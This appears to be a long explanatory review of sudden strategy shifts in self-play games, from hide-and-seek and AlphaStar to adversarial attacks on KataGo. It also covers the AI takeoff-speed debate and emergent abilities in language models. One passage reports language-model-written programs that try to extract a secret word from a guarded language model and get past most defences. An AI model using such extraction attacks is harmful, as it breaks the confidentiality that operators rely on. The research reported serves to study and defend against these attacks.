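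Copying can spread a tactic quickly even if every agent learns slowly. Suppose one agent in 30 discovers a tactic that makes it clearly better. In each round, every agent compares itself with another chosen at random and copies that agent if it has the tactic. The expected number of agents with the tactic rises from 1 to about 2, 4, 7, 13, 20, 27 and 30. After copying another agent and altering its settings, an agent had to play at least 1,000 games before copying again. If rounds came that often, the tactic would reach the whole population in about 7,000 games per agent, or less than 2% of the run. The population's average behaviour would change abruptly, though only one agent had learned the tactic through its own play.

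### Language models that write whole strategies

All the learners described so far change by small adjustments to a neural network's weights. Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025), in *Foundation Model Self-Play*, replaced these adjustments with a language model that writes each strategy as a computer program. A pursuer may steer straight at its target in one program and search a tree of possible futures in the next.

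Their main game is Car Tag, in which a fast car with a wide turning circle chases a slower but more agile opponent. The team compared four methods, each of which generated 250 programs per side.

| Method | What the language model is asked for | What the method keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | An improvement, given the latest result | One program per side |
| Novelty search | Something unlike the stored programs | Everything new, however badly it plays |
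| Quality-diversity | Something unlike the stored programs | New kinds of program, and the better of two similar ones |
| Open loop | Another program, with no results to learn from | One program per side |

The best pursuers from all four methods matched or beat the human-designed ones. Novelty search and the open loop had trouble producing good evaders. Quality-diversity did well on both sides, but statistical tests could not rule out chance. The language model may have learned good pursuit methods from textbooks, which would explain why it did so well without feedback.

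Larger steps clearly reached more of the strategy space. For comparison, Dharna and colleagues evolved programs through small hand-designed edits. After 100,000 rounds of these edits, the pursuers had filled only four of the 625 cells in a map of possible programs. Larger steps did not always produce stronger programs. Novelty search kept finding different strategies, but many were poor. The study does not establish whether strength rose in larger jumps, because it mostly compares the programs at the end of each run. Every program is a text file with a known place in the sequence, so researchers could test this by playing them all in order against one fixed panel of opponents.

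In the second game, attacking programs try to get a secret word out of a guarded language model. The three methods that used feedback beat six of seven defences. The seventh combined four of the earlier guards, and no single program could get past all four. The language model that wrote the attacks could produce a new one in one step, but still had difficulty combining several partial solutions. Defence was easier, and within ten rounds the new defences stopped all 18 attackers in a test set, although those attackers could not adapt.

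Two projects from 2026 followed such programs over successive rounds. The first, *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026), used Core War, a 1984 game in which programs share a computer's memory and try to crash one another. In each round, a language model evolved a program to defeat all the previous winners at once. After a single round against one opponent, the typical program beat only about 28% of a set of human-written programs. Over many rounds, the winners did better against this set, and winners from separate runs behaved more and more alike.

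The spinning-top picture predicts this convergence, with fewer styles near the top. But the same language model wrote the programs in every run, so some of the similarity may come from how that model tends to write them. The method also slows change by design, as fictitious play does, because each new winner joins a growing list of opponents.

The other project, *Beyond Static Evaluation* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026), evolved programs of 500 to 1,700 lines for a three-against-three game of capture the flag between boats. New champions join the pool of opponents. To get past plateaus, the system doubles the weight of the champion's hardest opponent. If five opponents start with 20% each, one doubling gives the hardest 40% and a second gives it 80%. As with PFSP in AlphaStar's league, one difficult opponent can soon determine which strategy scores best.

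After 400 rounds, the programs beat opponents they had never met in 62% of games, against 34% for the better of two rival systems using the same language model. They also contained tactics missing from the four hand-written programs that the search began with. Every 40 rounds, the team tested progress with 20 games against each of ten opponents. In early trials, scores from only three games had almost no relation to scores from 20 to 40. If 400 programs each have an even chance of winning a game against some opponent, about 50 will win three out of three, so a chart of three-game scores would show many jumps caused only by luck.

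### Waits, alternation and cycles

Hide-and-seek fits the prediction of long waits best. The seekers needed 75 million episodes to discover ramps and another 270 million to discover surfing, while the hiders learned to counter ramps in about 10 million. Both sides learn by the same method, so the difference probably lies in what each strategy requires. The hiders could already drag and lock boxes when ramps became a threat, so they only had to do the same with ramps. To surf, a seeker must bring a box to a ramp, climb the ramp, step onto the box, grab it and ride it to the fort, and it earns little or nothing until it can do all of this.

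Baker and colleagues had expected the ramp defence to be the last stage, and the next two surprised them. At 370 million episodes, no new strategy had appeared for 260 million episodes, and an observer might reasonably have concluded that training was finished.

Fast takeover is harder to confirm because the dates show when a strategy became noticeable, not how its share of games grew. If the growth equation is roughly right, agents saved during the long period before surfing became noticeable should already surf in a tiny but rising share of games.

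The two sides clearly took turns adapting. In the food variant, the hiders ate less as the seekers learned to chase, more once the hiders could build forts, about the same amount while the seekers were using ramps, and more again after the hiders had learned to defend against ramps. These two sides had trained against each other, unlike the snapshots in XLand's hide-and-seek test, so the alternation is good evidence of an arms race.

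None of these studies found a full cycle, in which an old strategy returns because it beats the newest one. Home defence returned in Capture the Flag, but the agents' internal rewards changed at the same time. Researchers could test for a cycle directly in hide-and-seek by playing seekers from every stage against hiders from every stage. If the final hiders lost to seekers that only run and chase, the six stages would partly form a loop.

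### What does not carry over to large runs

Strategies in hide-and-seek are easy to name because they involve boxes and ramps, while StarCraft has no equally simple list. Hide-and-seek also has few strategies to find. Baker and colleagues think agents will probably never go beyond the six stages in the game's present form, so it cannot show whether discoveries become rarer or more frequent in a game with thousands of possible plans.

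The waiting times do not transfer either. A hide-and-seek agent receives a reward at each of the last 144 steps of a game, whereas AlphaStar received its main reward once, at the end of a game lasting about ten minutes. The less frequent reward should slow discoveries in StarCraft for an agent that, unlike AlphaStar, starts without human strategies. OpenAI Five's network had about a hundred times as many parameters as the 1.6 million used for hide-and-seek, and the batch-size experiment suggests that a scaled-down version of a project may miss stages that the full version reaches.

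These experiments also do not isolate the effect of exploiters. Hide-and-seek and Capture the Flag had none, and the systems that keep old champions as opponents do not train agents solely to beat the current champion. In hide-and-seek, ordinary self-play was enough to produce abrupt changes of strategy. A team could use the published code to test whether exploiters would have brought the surfing stage forward by 200 million episodes, or prevented it by teaching the hiders to lock every box early on.

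## Results against human players and newly trained attackers

People who played against AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, or watched the matches, encountered only a few saved versions of each agent, usually months apart. A long, gradual improvement therefore appeared to them only as a difference between two match results. The hide-and-seek researchers had a training record that let them date a new strategy to within a few million episodes.

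### AlphaStar's ten wins and one loss

In December 2018, AlphaStar played five games each against two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, and won all ten. Vinyals and colleagues point out that this early version had an easier task than the later one. It could play only one race, on one map, it did not have to move a camera, and it could act more often. TLO was also not playing the race he plays professionally. A prototype that had to use a camera then lost a follow-up game to MaNa.

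AlphaStar's loss after ten straight wins is very little evidence of a decline, because it was a single game, played by a different prototype agent with a harder interface. The camera interface does weaken play somewhat. In a later test, imitation-trained agents beat the game's elite bot in 96% of games without the camera and 87% with it. Ten straight wins also don't prove complete dominance, since a player who wins 75% of games against an opponent will win ten in a row about one time in 18.

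### Three ratings on Battle.net

In 2019, the team entered three versions of the later, 44-day AlphaStar on Battle.net, StarCraft II's official server, under anonymous accounts.

| Version | Result against human players |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3,699 MMR on average, above 84% of players |
| Day 27 | Top 0.5% of players |
| Day 44 | 6,275 MMR as Protoss, 6,048 as Terran and 5,835 as Zerg, above 99.8% of players |

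The threshold for the top 0.5% was about 5,530 MMR. AlphaStar therefore gained at least 1,800 points in the first 27 days (roughly 68 a day), and on average no more than about 520 in the last 17 (roughly 31 a day).

These three ratings are too few to show whether the agent improved gradually or suddenly. They fit a smooth curve that gradually flattens, but they also fit an agent that made no progress until day 26 and gained 1,800 points overnight, or one that reached 5,500 in the first week and then hardly improved for three weeks. The ratings are also imprecise, because each day-44 rating comes from 30 games, which gives a standard error of about 130 points.

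The day-27 rating may also be too low. Vinyals and colleagues report that the account lost its anonymity after 50 games and that they stopped the test while the rating was still rising. If the true rating was higher, the later slowdown was sharper than it looks. Anonymity mattered because people who know they are facing AlphaStar may try things they would never try against a person.

The ratings inside the league rose steadily between the three tests, but the agents could have learned within a day a skill that matters only against people, and the ratings would not have shown it.

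### OpenAI Five between August 2018 and April 2019

OpenAI Five's public results worsened before they improved, although its rating rose throughout. In early August 2018, it won two out of three games against a team ranked in the 99.95th percentile, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*. Seventeen days later, it lost twice at The International, Dota 2's largest annual tournament. It lost to the professional team paiN Gaming in about 51 minutes and to a group of Chinese star players in 45, by OpenAI's account.

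The test conditions had changed more than the agent had. OpenAI notes that the opponents were significantly better, that a third party had picked the heroes, and that the last major restriction on the rules had been removed. It also judged that, for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both games, the agent had a good chance of winning. The human players could see some of the agent's weaknesses. PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players at The International* describes both human teams trapping the agent's heroes in situations where the agent could not find a way out.

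In its next public match, on 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. OpenAI credits the turnaround to eight times as much training compute. The agent had played about 10,000 years of Dota by The International and about 45,000 by the OG match.

The April version's 99.9% win rate against the August version corresponds to about 30 points of TrueSkill. Spread evenly over the 233 days between the two events, that is 0.13 points a day, and each day's version would beat the previous day's in about 50.5% of games. Nobody could see such a difference by watching. But a human team halfway between the two versions would win 94% of its games against the first and lose 94% against the second. (The real gap is probably smaller, given the bias towards later versions.)

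When OpenAI announced the win over OG, it revealed that the agent had already won private series against three other professional teams (Irpan, 2019). Irpan also pointed out that one ranking placed OG only 11th in the world by then. He thought the agent had gone from semi-professional to professional level mostly through more training and steady small improvements.

OG player Johan "N0tail" Sundstein told The Register (2019) that the team had thought the first game was theirs, though the second was "rough". In another interview, which Irpan quotes, he said that OG would surely win one game out of five, and would win very reliably if it could play fifty. He thought the agent had exploitable flaws in how it handled vision, meaning what each team can see of the map.

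### Four days open to everyone

From 18 to 21 April 2019, OpenAI let anyone challenge OpenAI Five in an online event called Arena, to learn whether people could reliably beat the agent. Visitors to an earlier tournament had found various tricks that beat OpenAI's one-against-one bot, although it had beaten several professionals. Before Arena opened, Irpan predicted that someone would find tricks that beat OpenAI Five too.

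Berner and colleagues report that OpenAI Five won 99.4% of 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams. Twenty-nine teams won the other 42 games. Human teams abandoned 3,140 of the games, sometimes before play had properly begun, and OpenAI counted all of these as wins for the agent. Without them, the agent still won 4,075 of 4,117 games, or 99.0%.

One team's ten wins in a row matter more here than the average result. If the team had only a 1% chance of winning each game, like everyone else, such a streak would practically never happen, so it must have found something that worked.

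ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* describes how the players used split-pushing, which meant avoiding team fights and pushing along separate lanes. They killed the agent's creeps, the small computer-controlled soldiers that walk down each lane, before these could reach the base. Buildings in Dota 2 are much harder to damage when no enemy creeps are nearby, so the agent could not break through. Meanwhile, the players' heroes used invisibility to slip past ambushes, hit buildings and run. They also bought items suited to destroying buildings, because the agent was slow to defend its ancient once they had exposed it.

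The results show little sign that the method spread and led to a breakthrough. OpenAI had switched off learning for the event, so every team faced the same agent. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reports that teams repeated whatever had worked, and players traded ideas on Reddit and Discord. The first human win came after 459 games, and only three teams had won by the thousandth. If wins had been spread evenly, there would have been about six by then, but chance could easily produce that difference.

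The totals support this. If one team won ten games, the other 28 shared 32 wins, so at most four of them can have won more than once. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) mentions three other teams with three straight wins each, which does not fit those totals, perhaps because changed line-ups were counted differently. GamesBeat puts the number of winning players at 115, whereas 29 separate teams of five would have 145, so some people seem to have won with more than one line-up and may have taken their know-how from one to another.

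Players evidently needed more than a good description of the method to carry it out. The 115 winners had a very high average solo rating of 6,500, and most teams had at most four days to practise. Greg Brockman of OpenAI told GamesBeat that nobody had found the sort of easy exploit that defeats hand-programmed bots. That seems fair, but it covers only four days of play, and N0tail's fifty games against a fixed opponent would be a different test.

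Arena also used only 17 of Dota 2's 117 heroes, which allow 6,188 different teams of five, compared with about 168 million for the full set. OpenAI had trained for several weeks with up to 25 heroes, but the agent's play with the added heroes reached only about the 95th percentile of players and was not improving fast enough to be ready for the match against OG. An opponent free to choose any hero would have had far more ways to surprise the agent.

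### Gaps that self-play could not close

Some of OpenAI Five's weaknesses had little to do with its opponents in training. During Arena, OpenAI staff gave examples while answering players' questions in a Reddit thread started by team member nadipity. The agent often used up unwanted items simply because its hand-written rules had bought them. Its inputs also omitted some information, such as where an enemy had cast Shrapnel, a spell that damages everyone in an area, so its heroes walked in, took damage and walked out again. In self-play both sides lack the same information, so neither learns to exploit the gap deliberately, and no amount of further training would reveal it.

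In the same thread, a staff member was fairly sure that the agent had placed wards much better in August 2018 than in April 2019, when it was stronger overall. This is one person's impression, but a rating could not have shown the decline, because gains elsewhere outweighed it.

AlphaStar never had an event like Arena, and Vinyals and colleagues say that their Battle.net tests do not directly measure how well it would withstand repeated attempts to exploit it. The accounts of its weaknesses come from individual games. TLO, who advised the team, found that the version with a camera did not always notice everything when he did several things at once. Replays also show strong players beating it with cannon rushes, which suggests a weakness that training with nine exploiters had not removed.

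People who studied the published games found other weaknesses. AlphaStar scouted, but seldom changed its plans much in response. In one game, the day-27 Terran agent had walled in its units with its own factories. Terran factories can lift off and move, but the agent destroyed one instead and began to rebuild it before the units had got out.

The day-44 Protoss and Terran agents won 20 of 27 Battle.net games against human Zerg players and 23 of 33 against everyone else. These results do not support the claim, also made by some viewers, that the league's Zerg agents relied so heavily on early attacks that the other two races never practised against a strong late-game Zerg. A league could plausibly fail in this way, and the viewers may still be right about the very best Zerg players, since the numbers are small and the opponents were not equally good.

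### A weak player that beats a superhuman one

Training a new agent solely to beat a finished one is a more thorough test than playing it against humans, who can try only a limited number of strategies. The best-documented case comes from Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones to surround territory. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, learned by self-play. It also searches through possible continuations before each move, and the amount of search is measured in visits. At 4,096 visits per move, it is much stronger than any human.

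In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained attackers against frozen copies of KataGo. An attacker started from random play and faced progressively stronger opponents, first later and later snapshots of KataGo, then the final version with increasing amounts of search. When planning its moves, the attacker could use a copy of KataGo's network to predict the replies. Its role is close to that of a main exploiter in AlphaStar's league, except that KataGo did not learn from the attacks.

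The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the rules for computer Go. Training the attacker took 20 GPU-days, 0.13% of what was used to train KataGo. A hand-written rule against early passing stopped the attack completely.

The team then attacked KataGo with that rule in place and found a more serious weakness. The second attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures it. This attack took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. For most of the game, KataGo's estimated chance of winning is over 99%, and it often doesn't fall until one move before KataGo loses the group.

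| Attack | KataGo version | Visits per move | Attacker wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early passing | Strongest of 2022 | No search | 99.9% |
| Early passing | Same, with the rule against it | No search | 0% |
| Ring | Strongest of 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| Ring | Strongest of 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| Ring, same attacker | May 2023, trained to resist | 32 | 0% |
| Ring, retrained attacker | May 2023, trained to resist | 4,096 | 47% |
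| Ring, retrained again | December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring, retrained again | May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

Both attackers play Go badly and lose to human amateurs, yet they beat KataGo, which beats those same amateurs. Wang and colleagues contrast this cycle with the spinning-top picture, in which play near the top of a game is mostly a matter of skill. The two don't quite conflict, because the attackers are nowhere near the top. But sorting strategies into layers of skill would not lead a reader to expect that one from a low layer can beat one from the highest.

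People can use the ring attack too. A Go expert on the team learned it from the attacker's games and, without a computer's help, won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert also won after giving the bot nine free stones, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used the attack to beat several more leading programs.

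### Repairs and new attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a ring attack was already under way. The original attacker's win rate fell steadily from one new network to the next. This gradual repair is one of the few with a published record of its progress, but it may be a poor guide to AlphaStar, where games against a troublesome exploiter could fill more than half of a main agent's schedule rather than 0.08%.

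The repair protected KataGo against that attacker, but not after the attacker had trained for another 1,155 GPU-days. The retrained attacker won 47% of games against the repaired program at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings but in a slightly different way. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that the December 2023 version was also vulnerable, and that KataGo's developer then added positions from newer attackers to its training. The researchers retrained the attacker once more, and it won 56% of games against the May 2024 version by building a larger and more oblong ring.

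Each round has made the attack harder. At lower levels of search, the May 2024 version lost far less often than the original, and Wang and colleagues found that each gain in the attacker's win rate took more computing against the repaired program. They think much more training of this kind might raise the computing needed to exploit KataGo beyond what is practical. They also suggest that a population of opponents like AlphaStar's league could be more robust than self-play alone.

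It is hard to judge from AlphaStar itself whether its exploiters trained long enough to find such weaknesses. Between resets, a main exploiter received at most about 2% of the training that a main agent received in 44 days. The ring attacker received 14% as much training as its target, and the target was fixed. But AlphaStar's exploiters started from human play, and the passing trick needed only 0.13% of its target's training, so a short search can be enough when the weakness is simple. Huang and colleagues later found weaknesses in a rebuilt league just by telling exploiters what to try. Neither the AlphaStar team nor the OpenAI Five team published a test in which a new attacker trained at length against the final agent.

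### How long the weakness had been there

KataGo's developers publish its snapshots, so Wang and colleagues could check whether the weakness was new. They tried the ring attacker on older versions playing without search. It worked well against a snapshot from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, but not against a much earlier one. An attacker from an early stage of their own training beat the earliest snapshot but failed against the later two.

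KataGo had therefore been vulnerable to the ring attack for about three quarters of its training, while its strength in ordinary games kept rising. In self-play it faced copies of itself, which did not play for the ring, so the weakness did not hurt it in training or lower its rating. Enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since 2019, and as far as the team knows, none of them had exploited the weakness. KataGo was eventually defeated because an opponent discovered the weakness, not because its own play had changed.

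The early snapshot complicates this a little. It may have lacked the weakness, in which case KataGo acquired it while getting stronger, or it may have needed a slightly different attack. Training a new attacker against each snapshot would show which explanation is right and whether such weaknesses appear and disappear gradually or suddenly.

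## Whether these games are evidence about sudden AI progress

KataGo's rating rose for years while the program had a weakness that a person could learn to exploit without a computer. Researchers disagree about whether general AI could cause a similar surprise by improving steadily on every chart and then, within days or months, having effects that could not be predicted from any of them. The game records are relevant to that disagreement only if jumps within a training run, or between a developer's public systems, make a sudden leap in general AI more likely.

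### Hours, months and years

Progress can be sudden on three timescales. Within a training run, agents' behavior can change over hours or days, as when the hiders in hide-and-seek learned to lock the ramps. A developer's new system can be far better than its last one, usually released months earlier. Across the field, the best system can pull far ahead of the trend that all developers had been following for years.

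A jump on one timescale may not show on another. The ramp defence took less than three hours of training, so between two releases six months apart it would be one change among many. Steady progress can also look sudden. AlphaStar's main agents improved steadily for 44 days, but someone who knew only StarCraft's built-in opponents would have seen a jump from bots that ordinary players could beat to an agent rated above 99.8% of players.

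### Steady progress where many people are trying

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues that important technologies rarely leap ahead across a whole field. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, he predicted that the world economy would double over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains his reasoning that anyone who can build something impressive could probably have built a slightly worse but still useful version a little earlier. The prediction is Christiano's best guess, and he gives a faster takeoff about a one in three chance.

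In an online debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky in late 2021, he stated two expectations behind the prediction. The first is that if many people are making slow, steady progress on a problem, most further progress won't come in giant jumps. The second is that if a problem is worth a lot of money, many people will usually be working on it. AI that could transform the economy would be worth trillions, so he expects its developers to compete in a very crowded field.

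DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, looks like a counterexample. Christiano compared it with the trend from 1980 to 2015, when Go programs gained about one "stone" of strength a year. DeepMind equates a stone with 230 Elo points. The first version of AlphaGo was four or five stones stronger than the best programs of four years earlier, which is close to the trend. Its 2017 successor was about 3,200 Elo points stronger than the 2012 programs. At the earlier pace of some 200 points a year, that gain would have taken 16 years instead of five. Christiano first estimated that the successor was five years ahead of the trend. After reworking the figures and allowing for faster hardware and ratings inflated by self-play, he changed his estimate to about ten.

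He accepts that Go had a jump, but he attributes it to the fact that hardly anyone had been investing in Go. Individual programmers had set the pace until a large lab with far more computing power took over. General AI already attracts huge investment, which leaves less room for a newcomer to do the same.

Critics point out that this argument depends on how a field is defined. One commenter asked why a successful start-up should count as a pioneer in an empty niche rather than as one of thousands of firms in the software industry. AlphaStar similarly belongs to both an uncrowded field and a crowded one. Few large teams were working on StarCraft agents in 2018, but many were working on deep learning.

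Another of Christiano's arguments fits the game records well, although he made it about evolution. Humans acquired language and science very quickly by evolutionary standards, which seems to show that intelligence can increase suddenly. Christiano replied that optimisation changes the trait it targets gradually but can change other traits fast, and evolution was not selecting apes for science. The agents in Capture the Flag trained to win, and their rating rose steadily, while habits such as following a teammate appeared and disappeared. KataGo trained to beat copies of itself and steadily improved at that, but its resistance to an unfamiliar attack did not improve as much. If general AI follows this pattern, the abilities that developers train for and measure should grow smoothly. Surprises would come from traits that nobody is optimising, and some of those could matter a great deal.

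### Smooth graphs with abrupt effects

Yudkowsky, who has argued since 2008 that AI could leap ahead very quickly, grants that someone can usually find a smooth curve behind a surprising event, but complains that they tend to find it afterwards. When Christiano measured Go strength in stones, Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had tried different measures in hindsight until AlphaGo looked predictable. Christiano had a good answer in this case, because the chart of the trend dated from 2014 and a stone was a fixed number of Elo points.

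The general worry is harder to answer, as hide-and-seek illustrates. A researcher who knows about box surfing could search old snapshots for its gradual spread, but nobody could have measured that spread at the time because the research team had not thought of box surfing.

Yudkowsky also argues that a small, smooth change in a cause can have an abrupt effect. Physics is continuous, he wrote, but does not always produce things that "look smooth to a human brain". His example is a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron produces 0.999 new ones on average, a single starting neutron leads to about 1,000 in total and the reaction dies out. At 1.001, the number of neutrons grows until something stops it. He expects AI that improves AI to have a similar threshold, so that a system just below it would not behave like a smaller version of a system just above it.

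The growth equation for a new strategy has the same kind of threshold as a nuclear chain reaction. A new strategy disappears if it is slightly worse than the old one and takes over if it is slightly better. Crossing the threshold slowly does not by itself produce a fast change. If the number of neutrons grows by a factor of 1.001 per generation, it takes almost 700 generations to double. Each generation in a reactor lasts a fraction of a second, so the growth looks explosive. If a "generation" of AI research took three months, doubling at the same rate would take about 170 years. Christiano and Yudkowsky therefore disagree largely about how far past the threshold the first self-improving systems will be and how short their research cycles will become. Christiano expects a system that is mediocre at improving AI to exist years before one that is great at it. Yudkowsky thinks the gap could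 be a month or even an hour.

How much warning people get also depends on what they measure. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a hypothetical AI whose intelligence triples every year on some scale that nobody has identified yet. Its rise from 5 to 15 leads only to a minor journal reporting better results on a benchmark, but its rise from 66 to 200 changes everything in society. Yudkowsky similarly expects economic output to stay on trend until very late, because it sums so many activities and regulation slows many of them.

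Yudkowsky's position is hard to test, as Christiano argued repeatedly. If ordinary measures can stay smooth until shortly before a leap, smooth progress is hardly evidence against the theory, and the theory makes few predictions that anyone can check in time. Yudkowsky agreed that his and Christiano's near-term forecasts might look much alike. For the same reason, AlphaStar's steady rise in rating is only weak evidence against his view.

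### Two later tests of the disagreement

In November 2021, Yudkowsky raised EfficientZero, a system that learned Atari video games from 100,000 frames of play, as a possible refutation of Christiano's view. The more data-efficient version of DeepMind's earlier MuZero, which replays past frames, had used 200 million frames, or 2,000 times as many, but had also reached higher scores. The writer Gwern Branwen estimated that this version would have needed only about four times as many frames as EfficientZero, rather than 2,000 times, to play equally well. Christiano replied that there had been improvements of roughly four times and two times in the two previous years, so another factor of four was no great surprise, and that few people had been working on this problem.

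Christiano and Yudkowsky also gave odds on whether AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a competition for school students, by 2025. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records Christiano's probability as below 8% and Yudkowsky's as above 16%. In the summer of 2025, experimental language models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. On this result alone, someone who had trusted both forecasters equally should now trust Yudkowsky at least twice as much as Christiano.

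That is a modest update, and it is more about the speed of progress than its suddenness, because a steep but steady trend would also have reached gold in time. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) found that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any they had solved. Because the medal has a fixed pass mark, the same systems might have missed it or cleared it easily with a slightly different set of problems.

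### AlphaStar and the missing "what if"

Other commentators doubted that games had much to do with general AI. *AlphaStar: Impressive for RL progress, not for AGI progress*, a 2019 post on the discussion site LessWrong, praises AlphaStar for learning useful concepts, such as staying out of a unit's range, in a game with so many possible actions. (RL is reinforcement learning, and AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can handle a very wide range of tasks.) But the post argues that the agent had no causal reasoning. A person may foresee how an opponent could respond to an attack and choose a different move, but in AlphaStar's league, one agent had to stumble on the counter-attack before others could learn to avoid losing to it. With this method, covering as many strategies as people do might take more computing power than even DeepMind could supply.

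On this view, a jump in AlphaStar's training would mean only that agents in the league had found another move and counter-move. It would be little evidence about a system that could work out both in advance.

Christiano replied in the comments that causal reasoning is just another type of computation and that training could eventually find it. He pointed out that DeepMind's Go network plays at a professional level without searching ahead, even in positions it has never encountered. AlphaStar's policy had only about 80 million parameters, and he guessed that existing methods would need between a trillion and a quadrillion parameters to compete with people.

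The post's author suspected that DeepMind was giving up on beating the very best players, but withdrew the suspicion after a newer version of AlphaStar won four of five exhibition games against Serral, the 2018 world champion. Another player at the same event won seven of ten games against AlphaStar. The author still held to the diagnosis. In its one loss to Serral, AlphaStar kept building the same units after his late-game army had started to destroy them.

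The larger claim, that known reinforcement-learning designs could never produce genuine causal reasoning, now looks doubtful. Language models trained on human text and then with reinforcement learning now write difficult mathematical proofs, which require long chains of if-then reasoning. A defender of the claim could answer that those models learned to reason from the text. Either way, AlphaStar's weakness at planning did not indicate how soon other systems would overcome it.

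### XLand as the first step of a series

Some readers had the opposite reaction to XLand, because a single agent could play games it had never trained on. Fortune (2021) reported that DeepMind's Max Jaderberg saw the work as an essential step towards general agents, and quoted someone outside the company who called it "the G in AGI".

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, called XLand the GPT-1 of goal-directed AGI. GPT-1 was OpenAI's small, early predecessor to the language model GPT-3, and Kokotajlo expected that two more papers, with perhaps a thousand times as much computing, would bring the equivalent of GPT-3 for agents. He was frightened by how soon this might happen. But he was predicting fast progress rather than a jump, because he thought the agents would get "smoothly better and better" as developers enlarged them.

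A commenter in the same thread gave three reasons for doubt. XLand's laws of physics never changed, so the agents faced new layouts and goals but not new rules. The goals used only simple logic. And on some tasks the agent seemed to try things at random until one worked, which requires recognising success but not planning for it. Kokotajlo answered that humans and their ancestors also evolved under one set of physical laws. He offered to bet that networks ten times as large, with ten times the training, would do decently on goals in a richer logic. Marius Hobbhahn estimated that the XLand agents had about 3.5 million parameters, fewer than a fruit fly has synapses, so there was room to make them larger.

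Part of the criticism did not apply to DeepMind's next agent, AdA, which worked out hidden rules that varied between tasks. DeepMind then changed direction and built SIMA 2 on a language model. The general-purpose agents that people now use for programming and research are also built on language models.

Kokotajlo was therefore broadly right that capable general agents would arrive within a few years, though "the equivalent of GPT-3" is too vague to score exactly. They did not come from enlarging XLand's agents, and another comment on the same result was closer to the actual route when it suggested combining GPT-3's knowledge with the skills of game-playing agents. The change of method would have surprised a forecaster who only extrapolated XLand's scores, but someone who also followed language models could have seen it coming. That supports Christiano's claim that there are usually some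 signs of a new approach before it overtakes the old one.

### When the measure makes the jump

Researchers also disagree about whether language models progress suddenly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines emergent abilities as abilities that are absent in smaller models and appear suddenly once size or computing passes some threshold. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the suddenness may come from how researchers score the answers.

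Suppose a model has to give a ten-digit answer, and only a fully correct answer passes the test. If the model gets each digit right half the time, independently of the others, it passes 0.1% of the time. At 80% per digit it passes 11% of the time, at 95% it passes 60%, and at 99% it passes 90%. As accuracy per digit improves gradually, the pass rate stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. A score that gave credit for each correct digit, or used the probability the model assigns to the correct digit, would show the earlier progress.

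*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts this in a general form. Let Z_s be a continuous score for a model of size s, and let τ be the pass mark. The benchmark then reports

A_s = P(Z_s > τ)

If Z_s varies little between attempts, A_s increases steeply as the average score crosses τ, no matter how slowly that average is rising.

*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) defends the theory and proposes a way to test it. Researchers would give models of different sizes both a continuous score and a pass-or-fail score, use the continuous score to predict where the pass-or-fail score will rise sharply, and compare the prediction with the result. A sudden break in the continuous score itself would count against the theory.

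Several groups have reported such breaks. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the choice of measure explains some emergent abilities, but researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous scores, in the loss on individual examples and in networks' internal representations during single training runs. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found sharp rises in the probability of the correct next word or word fragment. Altering a few attention heads, the parts of the network that pick out relevant earlier text, could also produce an ability early, which suggests that the network had lacked something small and specific.

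*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) adds that chance plays a large part in whether a model learns a skill. Models that differ only in their random seed can fall into two groups, one with the skill and one without, and the split remains under continuous scoring. Suppose that models with the skill score 90% and those without it score 10%, and that two runs in ten learn it at one model size but eight in ten at the next. The average score rises from 26% to 74%, although every model still scores either 10% or 90%. A lab that trains one model of each size has a 64% chance of seeing a leap from 10% to 90%.

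These results are compatible with the smooth curves that developers use to plan training. If a model learns thousands of small skills, each abruptly but at different times, its total score can rise almost in a straight line.

### What this explains in the games

| Observation | Can the measure explain it? |
|---|---|
| An agent goes from losing nearly every best-of-five match to winning nearly every one | Yes, a steadily rising rating can produce this |
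| XLand participation rises early and percentile scores later | Largely, because participation counts one rewarded step as success |
| OpenAI Five's rating bends upwards late in training | Partly, because OpenAI tested old versions on a newer edition of the game |
| Hiders start locking the ramps | No, the number of locked ramps changes too |
| KataGo suddenly loses to ring attacks | No, it was already vulnerable, and what changed was the opponent |

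The metric argument works best for scores with a pass mark, such as match wins and participation. The AlphaStar team could have applied the proposed test to its 17 held-out strategies. If the main agents' win rates against each strategy had been rising steadily, the team could have predicted the day the agents would pass.

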